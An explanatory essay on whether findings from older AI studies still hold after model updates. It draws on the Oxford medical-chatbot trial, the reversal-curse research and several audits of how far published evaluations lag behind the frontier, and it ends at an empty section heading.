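# Do older AI studies still apply after a model update? Weighing the evidence and testing again

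## The dispute over older AI studies

A study of an AI system describes that system as it was when researchers tested it. Running, reviewing and printing the study can take a year or two, by which time the developer will usually have released several newer models. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 papers from the year to July 2026 and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the paper appeared. Critics of almost any study can therefore object that the model tested was old and the result no longer applies. Sometimes they are right, but the model's release date alone can't show whether they are, and a hospital choosing software or a regulator writing rules needs some way to judge the objection.

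A medical trial at the University of Oxford drew this reply in early 2026, and the exchange that followed contains most of the difficulties.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to pick a step on the scale and name the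 conditions behind their choice.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta or Command R+ from Cohere. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions, succeeding in more than 40% of cases according to *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* in Science News. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing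 a course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

The transcripts help explain the gap. The table compares what each model did with the full scenario and what it did in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
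| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Part of the loss came from what participants told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was or how bad it was. Wording also mattered. When two people described the same bleed around the brain, GPT-4o told one to go to the emergency department and the other to lie down in a dark room. More was lost after the model replied. Participants' final answers contained a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did, so many people received the right suggestion and did not use it.

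The researchers also checked whether tests without people would have predicted these results. Exam questions did not predict them. On some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching questions from medical licensing exams while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients did not predict them either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores from scenario to scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This matters for the later argument because most of the evidence about newer models comes from tests without people.

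### Roose's objection and the replies

Bean and colleagues posted a preprint in April 2025 and published the article in *Nature Medicine* on 9 February 2026, almost sixteen months after the last participant finished. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, pointed out that the participants used only three models, all old by then. Axios reported his objection in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* and added that OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

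OpenAI made much the same point to The New York Times, whose report The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. A spokesperson said the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data that they invented fewer facts and made fewer errors in urgent situations. The spokesperson also said current ChatGPT models were roughly six times more likely than the earlier one to ask a follow-up question.

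None of the trial's authors appears to have answered Roose directly. The closest thing to a reply is a comment that Adam Mahdi, the senior author, made to Science News. He said the models were state of the art in late 2024 and already so accurate that more medical knowledge could hardly have helped: "The problem was interaction with people." Bean and colleagues had acknowledged in the article that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit.

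Mahdi's argument is strong for naming conditions, one of the trial's two measures. The models alone had about five percentage points left to gain, while people using them scored some sixty points lower than the models did alone. A newer model that only knew more medicine could close very little of that gap. His argument is much weaker for the other measure, choosing a course of action. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so a newer model with better judgment about urgency would have plenty of room to improve, and some of that improvement might reach the user.

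OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions deserves more weight than its general assurance, since it addresses a cause of failure that the researchers had seen in the transcripts. But the figure, as reported, came without the starting rate, so a sixfold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 12% or from 10% to 60%. Follow-up questions also help only when people leave out information, not when they read the right suggestion and ignore it.

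In the same news report, Dr Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, raised the separate concern that people asking about an invented illness may behave differently from people asking about their own. This is a matter of external validity, or how far a result holds beyond the people, tasks, systems and time studied. An outdated model is one of several threats to external validity, and using a newer model would not have addressed Goh's concern.

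### Whether anyone has repeated the trial

A reproduction reruns a study on the original model to check whether the first result was a fluke. A re-test runs the same evaluation on a newer model to see whether the result still holds. Only a re-test could settle the dispute with Roose. A reproduction is possible only while the original model is available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists GPT-4o among the models with a formally announced retirement date. It reports that 41.6% of model mentions in biomedical papers are of models that face retirement within two years of publication or have already been retired. Llama 3 is safer because Meta released the model for anyone to download.

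As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a re-test of the Oxford trial on newer models, though Mahdi has said that he plans further studies "over time". Paying participants is unlikely to be the obstacle. Bean and colleagues paid each person £2.25, or about £2,900 for the final sample, and have put their data and code online. Staff time and ethical approval cost more, and trials with people have their own problems, as the research group METR found in its trials of software developers using AI tools.

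Two related studies do not settle the question. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed the models' communication in twelve of the Oxford conversations, so the study covers only the older models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests three newer models, including GPT-5.5, on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. No patients took part, so the results are relevant to the course-of-action measure but not to conversations with patients.

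The closest later study with real people is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which put a symptom-checking chatbot into the Fitbit app. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation and was instructed only to stay on health topics. The other four drew out more information, through set questions or a minimum number of exchanges, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants whose cases doctors reviewed, these four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. A list counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant.

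That supports the Oxford account of why people got poor advice, and it suggests that developers can fix part of the problem. It does not show whether a chatbot now beats a search engine, because Breda and colleagues had no group without AI. They also scored the chatbot's list, whereas the Oxford team scored people's own conclusions, so they did not measure the second loss in the Oxford transcripts. And the user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had replaced by the time the paper appeared. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), an even more recent trial offered to 5,960 US adults, found that people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a structured chatbot than after using a lightly instructed one. Preparing for an appointment is a different task from deciding whether to see a doctor at all.

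So the trial's finding about conversation has some later support, while its comparison with ordinary web searching has had no direct test since 2024.

### What changes in an update

Several parts of ChatGPT can change, together or separately, and users often see no sign of it. Yet people speak of "the new ChatGPT" as if one thing had replaced another.

The deepest change is to the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to turn a question into an answer. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. A product name is less specific, since the company can change the model and keep the name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 the same questions in March and June. Its success rate on a task about prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as VentureBeat reported at the time.

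Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that this apparent collapse was a change in how the model responded to certain prompts. They saw no evidence that it had lost any ability, and said that slightly different prompts would bring the ability out. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, settings, tools and budget. An old prompt can elicit a new model's abilities poorly, so even a re-test can mislead.

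A developer can also change the reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. It can add tools such as web search, or a memory of earlier chats. It can change the routing, the rules for which model receives a request. Iacono cites Anthropic's report that requests to Claude Fable 5 could go to another model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered a safeguard. The developer can also change its product rules, the standing instructions on what to refuse, when to recommend a doctor and when to ask the user a question. The Fitbit trial shows how much instructions alone can matter, since its versions differed in their prompting strategy.

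The harness is all the software around a model in a test or product, including the prompts, tools, memory, step limits and retry rules. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. But the Oxford trial had a harness too. Participants typed into the researchers' own chat window, which passed their messages to the models through the companies' interfaces for programmers, so they were using GPT-4o without the ChatGPT product around it. Between the trial and today's ChatGPT, both the model and the harness differ, so a better result would not by itself show which of them caused the improvement.

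### Two ways of going wrong

Iacono treats part of the problem as grammatical. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" is a dated observation and stays true, while "large language models score 68%" is a claim about whatever models exist when someone reads it. The first kind of error is to restate the dated observation as the general claim.

The Oxford team's article concludes only that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care, but their public statements went further. On their project page, Bean and colleagues wrote that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", and in the University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne said that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Both statements may have been true in February 2026, but the trial could not establish either, because its last conversation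 took place in October 2024. By 2026 the claim had lost some of its currency, meaning the degree to which evidence still supports a conclusion after the systems have changed.

The opposite error is to reject a sound result because of its date. The physician Vinay Prasad called a June 2026 paper on medical AI "already obsolete" because its latest tests were at least four months old. His complaint about slow journals is fair, but the age of the tests doesn't show whether a newer model would have done any better. Roose's point about the Oxford trial was narrower and correct. It is a reason to re-test, but little evidence of what the result would be.

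OpenAI gave a better reply to another study. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how a member of its health team responded to a study that made the model choose one multiple-choice answer after a single message. The team reran the evaluation on the researchers' released data and let the model respond freely. In over 80% of the apparently worrying cases, it asked for more information. This doesn't show that the model judged the urgency correctly, or that a newer model had fixed the fault, since the team changed how the model was tested. But the team did test its objection, using data that outsiders could use to check the result.

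Both errors rest on a presumption, a claim people accept until someone supplies evidence against it. Someone who says "Chatbots still make terrible doctors" presumes that nothing important changed after 2024, and someone who says "the models were outdated" presumes that something did. Which presumption should stand depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence or lose the point. If readers discarded every outside study once its model had a successor, they would have little evidence left except figures like OpenAI's, which come from the company whose product is in question. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on the development of AI systems are internal to the companies.

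## Separating the claims in an older study

A new model may disprove one claim in a paper without affecting another, though people usually call the whole paper outdated. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a week after publication someone may release a system that "outperforms your result or invalidates your result". The old measurement is still correct when a new system outperforms the old one, and whether the new system invalidates anything depends on what the paper claimed.

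*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) contains most of the kinds of claim that matter here. It reported that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that "B is A". The researchers invented people and achievements, such as a Daphne Barrington who directed *A Journey Through Time*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means they gave the already trained model some extra training. Thirty facts put the name first and thirty put the description first, each in thirty wordings. For facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 could go from description to name 96.7% of the time and from name to description 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it could go from name to description 50.0% of the time and from description to name 0.0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

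The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

### What a newer result can refute

"GPT-3 scored 0.1% on this test in 2023" describes one model at one time, so only a failed reproduction on the same GPT-3, or a mistake in the data or code, could refute it. A conclusion that omits the model's name is easier to refute. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) describes an April 2026 *PLOS One* paper which concluded that doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, though every AI answer in the study came from GPT-4o. Turner did not object to the study's design. If a newer model beat the students, that would refute the claim about generative AI but not the finding about GPT-4o.

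An existence claim is a claim that at least one system can do something. Berglund and colleagues made one in passing when they reported that GPT-4 can work out that "B is A" if "A is B" appears in the prompt. One genuine success establishes such a claim, and later failures, even by better models, do not count against it. Someone could still overturn it by showing that the success was not genuine, for instance because the model had memorised the answers. An update can also take the ability away from users if the developer retires the model or makes its successor refuse.

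The claim "Language models cannot do this" is much easier to refute, because one success that meets the claim's conditions is enough. In a footnote, Berglund and colleagues limited their claim to auto-regressive models such as GPT-3 and Llama-1, which learn by predicting the next piece of text from what came before. They also acknowledged that a negative result is hard to prove, because some training method they had not tried might work. In the comments under their LessWrong post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a co-author explained that by a counterexample they had meant a model that infers "B is A" without having seen any document in which B comes before A.

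One of the paper's own examples was that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A current chatbot that gets this right doesn't refute the claim, because it may have met the fact in that order during training or looked it up. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) contains better counterexamples. GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. That result refutes the claim that no language model can reverse facts, but the narrower claim about models like Llama still stands. The same paper then introduced a new fine-tuning method that raised Llama's own score by about 70 percentage points. After that, the strongest defensible claim was that such models fail to reverse facts under ordinary training.

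Some claims that a model cannot do something are theorems, which experiments can't refute. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified model that stores what it learns in a single matrix. Forward facts fill one block of the matrix, and reversed facts would have to go in another. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the model gives the right answer to a reversed question exactly the same score as any wrong one. If a real model can reverse facts, it does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The paper then avoids the failure by changing the training data.

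Readers often make these claims broader than the researchers did. *The Reversal Curse*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, presented the finding as an argument against the idea that ever-larger language models will solve all problems. The experiments partly support this, since GPT-3 failed in the same way at every size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. But developers change much more than size between one model and the next. If a differently trained successor could reverse facts, the GPT-3 result would still be correct, but it would no longer support the broader argument.

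Rates and rankings go out of date fastest. Iacono quotes OpenAI's figures on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the two evaluations used different prompts and tools. The older figure is still right for GPT-4o but useless for estimating how its successors perform. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, sees no reason to care whether an obsolete GPT beat an obsolete Gemini. He finds the highest score in a group of models more useful, because it shows how close the task is to being solved. He finds failures that all the models share most useful, because they may come from the technology and not from one product. In the Oxford trial, for example, he ignores how the three models ranked and keeps the finding that all of them did much better with the full scenario than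 with real people.

Like Reiter, I expect shared failures to last longer than rankings. But models from the same year also share training methods, and developers tend to change those at about the same time, so a shared failure may disappear from many models at once.

Models from several companies once miscounted the letters in a word. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) class that failure as expired.

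A gap between two scores can remain after both scores change. If a later model named 95% of the parents and 60% of the children, both of GPT-4's rates would be out of date, but most of the gap would remain. To refute a claim about a gap, someone has to measure both sides on the newer model, so a higher score on medical questions alone doesn't show that the gap in the Oxford trial has closed.

Claims about mechanisms are harder still to refute with a test score. Berglund and colleagues suggested that training on "A is B" changes what the model stores about A but not what it stores about B. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined how models represent facts after training that improves reversal scores. They found little evidence of a single stored fact that works in both directions, and the models seemed to store the forward and reversed versions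 separately. So a model can pass the reversal test while the explanation for the old failure remains largely right. Refuting that explanation would take evidence from inside the newer model.

Some studies measure how AI affects people. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) found the effect named in its title, and its third study compared four interventions with a neutral condition, both immediately and two weeks later. The findings about the original participants still stand after a model update, but a newer model might persuade people more strongly, or its developer might tell it to avoid the subject. Either would change the estimate for current products, and finding out would require testing the newer model with people.

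### Model age and claim currency

Iacono's distinction between model age and claim currency follows from these differences. A paper's model age is the time between the release of the newest model tested and the paper's publication. Currency applies to each claim separately, so one paper can contain both an outdated claim and one that is as well supported as ever.

He also separates three kinds of distance between a study and the present. Calendar distance is the number of days since the model's release, and is the only one he measured in his audit of 40 papers. Generational distance is the number and scale of the releases since then. Two models may both be 200 days old, one with no successor and the other with three. System distance covers changes to the harness, routing and settings around the model. It can grow overnight without a new model, so it matters most for claims about what a product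 refuses or how much it costs to run.

Iacono then sorts claims into four groups by how sensitive they are to updates.

| Claim | Examples | Sensitivity to updates | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI can" or "AI cannot" | High after a major new model or a large change of harness | Date the claim, list newer models when the paper is accepted, and re-test selected cases if the conclusion might change |
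| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, routing, tool use, speed, cost | High when the product, its rules or its harness change | Report the full configuration and say which changes should prompt a review |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of failure, effects of prompts, calibration | Variable, since a pattern may persist when the score changes | Re-test typical failures and say which mechanism should carry over |
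| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow | Often lower, though the model is still part of what people experienced | Record the model's details and consider whether the effect depends on its abilities or design |

Iacono says plainly that nobody has validated this proposal. It is unknown whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same row, or whether using the table leads to better decisions. The first row also combines "AI can" and "AI cannot" claims, which belong in separate rows because one genuine success permanently settles the first kind and refutes the second.

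### What a study of a closed model can support

Some claims had weak support beyond the day of the test even before any update. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, compare closed models, where users send text to a hidden system and get text back, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They describe three problems with closed models:

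- Versioning: the company can change or withdraw the model, so a result applies reliably only to the runs that produced it.
- Credit assignment: hidden instructions, filters and search tools may be responsible for behaviour that researchers attribute to the language model.
- Information restriction: the company returns only text, and some tests need the probabilities that the model gave to words it did not choose.

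How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to infer. A closed model is good enough for an existence claim, or for producing something that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring how well a closed model performs requires solving the versioning problem. Comparing it with other models also requires solving credit assignment, and explaining its behaviour from its outputs requires solving all three problems. Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings is impossible with a closed model. Open weights are enough for all the other aims, but this one may also require the training data or code.

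One of the reversal-curse study's two main measures compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name. The other was based on the model's answers. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, that lets researchers look up the probability of a word they choose. A re-test on current closed models could therefore repeat the measure based on answers but probably not the one based on probabilities.

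Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models. They make an exception for studies of how AI affects people and society, which should generally use the products people actually use. A hospital choosing a chatbot does not need such a strict standard, because it cares how the whole product behaves. They accept that researchers could evaluate a complete product if the company kept it fixed. But the hospital would not learn from such an evaluation why the product did well, so it could not assume that another product built on the same model would do equally well.

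### Wrong when published, or outdated since

A quick way to tell a flawed result from an outdated one is to ask whether the objection to it would still hold if no newer model had appeared. If it would, the result was flawed from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the claim that GPT-4 had got worse would still hold.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives another example, a 2024 study which reported that GPT models had human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg later found that many of these preferences reversed when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", so the labels had been affecting the original answers. Repeating the original test on a newer model would not fix this flaw, and similar answers might seem to confirm a finding that was never sound.

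Readers can also miss such flaws when they focus on the age of the models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit of a study on how consistently language models describe the structure of a prompt. Of the seven claims and assumptions its authors checked, only one remained strongly supported, and they found every failure without collecting new data. By August 2026, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available to query, so a critic could easily have blamed the models' age and missed the problems the audit found.

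The writer and developer Andrew Mayne makes both kinds of objection in *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication*. He complains that papers often test models that are two or three years old, but he attributes the reversal-curse study's result to its training format. By his account, the researchers put each question in the user's message and each answer in the assistant's reply. He argues that chat models learn mainly from the reply, so the model never properly learned the connection. He trained a model on made-up books and authors in that format, then moved the facts into the reply, and reports that the model could then answer in both directions.

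Mayne's description, which would have made the finding wrong even in 2023, does not fit the main experiment. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned base GPT-3 models, which had not been trained as chat assistants, on plain statements. They report in their appendix that they did not "mask loss on prompts", so the models learned from the whole text, including the part Mayne thinks they ignored. They found the same failure in a Llama model trained without OpenAI's service. They had also tried paraphrases, a question-and-answer format, and extra examples that gave other facts in both orders.

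A co-author made the point about the appendix in a LessWrong reply to a commenter who had described an earlier test with a similar change of format. That test used only one name, Tom Cruise, and the co-author suggested that the model might have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" in answer to anything. Mayne's essay describes several invented authors, which would help with that problem. But it gives no scores and doesn't specify whether any training example put an author's name before the book's title. If some did, the training data contained the facts in both orders, and the model had nothing to infer.

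The celebrity experiment is more open to criticism. A co-author agreed that Tom Cruise was a poor example after a commenter pointed out that sources give his mother different names. A bigger problem is that the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the child only where it had already named the parent correctly. Selecting questions by success in one direction would produce some gap even in a model with no trouble reversing facts. Llama-1 models showed a similar gap on the same pairs, which is cleaner evidence because their answers played no part in the selection. These points hold regardless of how newer models perform.

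### Sorting the claims in one abstract

The checks fit into a short procedure that a reader can apply to any abstract:

1. Split the abstract into single claims, and add to each the system tested, the date and the conditions.
2. Look for flaws that were present at publication. If a claim fails here, a newer model is beside the point.
3. Decide what type of claim each one is, and write down what result would refute it.
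4. Compare that with the newer result on offer.

The table applies the third step to the abstract of the reversal-curse paper. The claim about what causes GPT-4's gap comes from the version the researchers posted on LessWrong.

| Claim | Type | Newer result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Llama-1 could not reverse invented facts after fine-tuning | Dated observation | None |
| Auto-regressive models trained on "A is B" do not automatically learn "B is A" | Universal claim | A model of this type, with ordinary training, reverses facts it has seen in only one order |
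| The failure holds across model sizes and families | Universal claim | A larger model or another family of the same type passes the same test |
| Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt | Existence claim | None |
| GPT-4 named 79% of parents and 33% of children | Rates and a gap | None for GPT-4; for current models, equal scores in both directions |
| The reversal curse causes GPT-4's gap | Mechanism | None directly, since the answer depends on what was in GPT-4's training data |

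Queen and Zou classify the reversal curse as weakened in newer models. That is a good reason to stop quoting GPT-4's 33% as if it described current chatbots. The weakening would be evidence against the universal claim only if the newer models had seen the facts in only one order and could still reverse them.

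## Identifying the tested system and its age

Readers can use a newer result to challenge an old claim only if they know which system produced the old result, and sometimes even the researcher doesn't know. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT to help produce his audit of 40 papers, then described that system on the form he recommends to others. ChatGPT did not show him the exact version or the routing, and he had not logged the session times, settings or cost, so he reported all of these as unknown. Only seven of the 40 papers gave a dated snapshot or anything as precise. Most of the others gave only names such as ChatGPT, GPT-4o or Copilot.

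### Reading the methods section

Seven details are enough to compare a tested system with another system. The last column gives suggestions for readers when a paper omits one of these details.

| Detail | What to look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The developer's exact identifier, with its date if it has one | List the versions the product could have run at the time |
| Date of testing | The first and last day | Place it between the newest tested model's release and the paper's first appearance |
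| Price tier | The flagship model or a cheaper sibling, such as GPT-4o mini | Do not assume the flagship |
| Reasoning setting | On or off, and how much reasoning it allowed | Check whether the model had one; few did before late 2024 |
| Tools | Web search, document retrieval, running code | Read "cannot" as "could not in this set-up" |
| Harness | Product or programming interface, standing instructions, step limits, retries | Look for published code |
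| Prompts | Exact wording, worked examples, number of runs | Look for an appendix, or ask the researchers |

Researchers sometimes add models during revision, so the date a journal received a manuscript doesn't reliably show when testing ended. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) found that in 11 of 556 journal articles with a known date of receipt, the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript, though some of those dates may be wrong.

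Stating when a model was tested can change the argument about whether a study is outdated. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so the model was 100 days old when the Oxford trial recruited its first participant and 637 days old when *Nature Medicine* published the article. A defender of the trial can accurately cite the lower figure, and a critic the higher one.

Some studies don't test a specific model, so readers have to go by the date of the data instead. A May 2026 paper in *Science* used data from 2024 to report how 95,000 US undergraduates used and misused AI. Education researchers Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell point out in *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026) that chatbots learned to handle images and audio midway through the data collection, and that models with stronger reasoning arrived after it. They also object that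 the survey question missed students who used AI to answer multiple-choice questions, a problem that collecting newer data with the same question would not fix.

Many papers identify the system they tested only as "ChatGPT". In *Frontier Lag*, the largest audit of the problem, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 1,897 such papers among the 12,668 whose models they could score. The model tested was often older than ChatGPT's standard model at the time. In 75 of these papers, the full text names an OpenAI model and the tests appear to date from after GPT-4o's release. In 46 of the 75, the named model was older than GPT-4o.

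Settings can matter as much as the model's name. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, at its best settings. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that nine downgrades, such as an older model, a simpler harness and no tools, would together lower the score to 9.9%, but nobody ran that final configuration. Six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons, and the three measured steps each changed the model as well as the setting. Their example shows how losses could multiply, but not how large they are in any real paper.

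### The gap in capability

For their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and the two researchers checked its work by coding a sample by hand.

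They wanted to know how far each paper's model was from the frontier. A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Their yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. Different models have taken different benchmarks, so averaging their scores would be unfair. Epoch instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, using a method from exam design called item response theory. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A score means nothing alone, but the difference between two scores does. For each paper, the audit calculated:

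gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and Gringras and Salahshoor put a full generation at about 12 points. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model.

This calculation needs a test date, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave one. For the rest, the audit assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The result depends heavily on that assumption. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 points with a one-year delay. Among the 746 scored papers that stated a test date, the median was only 3.52 points.

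The smaller figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but it comes from an unusual group of papers. Medical papers stated a date much more often than coding papers (28% versus 5%), and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully.

The result depends about as much on how "ChatGPT" is classified. The audit counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Counting it as the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, on any plan, lowers the median to 2.21 points, and excluding those papers gives 7.49. The median paper therefore tested a model behind the frontier, but the gap could be anywhere from a fifth of a generation to slightly more than a whole one. Any citation of the 10.45 figure should include the assumptions behind it.

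The gap also grew, by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers were improving at roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2023 figure equals the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 because nearly every paper that year tested either the frontier model or one 12.63 points below it.

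Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, which they do not add up into one score:

- Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the frontier model at the time of testing.
- Tier lag is the distance to a stronger sibling that the same developer released within 90 days of the tested model, as when a paper tests GPT-4o mini although GPT-4o is available.
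- Missing configuration covers the settings, tools and prompts that a paper does not report.

The audit's figure for tier lag is fragile. The median was 12.63 points in the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling existed, but the audit had selected those papers because the difference was positive. More than half of them pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which the audit dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54 points.

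The evidence that papers omit configuration details is stronger because it does not depend on the index. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether the mode was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 full texts, 36 reported every applicable setting.

Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Some of these conclusions may be justified, since the audit counts a test of many frontier models the same way as a test of one cheap model.

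In this audit, papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive conclusions, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of even one point. The audit therefore doesn't support the assumption that a discouraging result probably came from an especially outdated model.

### The gap in time

Other audits measure model age in days instead of capability points. Gabashvili did this for 1,845 evaluations published between 2023 and November 2026. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. But the share of papers that appeared after the developer had released a successor kept rising, from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. Developers now release models so often that a paper with the same delay in days is more generations behind than before.

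She also reports the results of Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), who examined 5,343 medical papers. The newest model in each paper had a median age of 14.2 months at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health-related papers in her own collection had the same median age.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched the medical database PubMed and could calculate a lag for 5,775 records. The mean lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in mid-2026. Some growth was inevitable because a model that nobody updates ages three months every quarter. They estimate that researchers moving to newer models offset 56% of that aging.

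| Audit | Papers measured | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 in several fields | Capability points behind the best model at the time of testing | Median 10.45, or 3.52 with stated dates |
| Gabashvili | 1,845, mostly health-related | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 474 |
| Kim and colleagues | 5,343 medical | Months from the newest model's release to publication | Median 14.2 |
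| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical | Quarters from the model family's latest release to publication | Mean rose from 1.33 to 6.08 |
| Iacono | 40, chosen for variety | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 281 |

These results are hard to compare because only Gringras and Salahshoor count a model's age up to the date of testing. The others count up to publication, which adds the time for writing and review. Age in days also doesn't show differences in capability between model tiers. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so they are the same age, although Opus is more capable.

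The samples differ too. Gabashvili took nearly all her 2023 and 2024 papers from earlier reviews but found nearly all her 2026 papers through her own searches, so part of her trend may come from the change of source. Iacono chose his 40 papers to cover many topics and does not claim they are typical.

### Where the delay comes from

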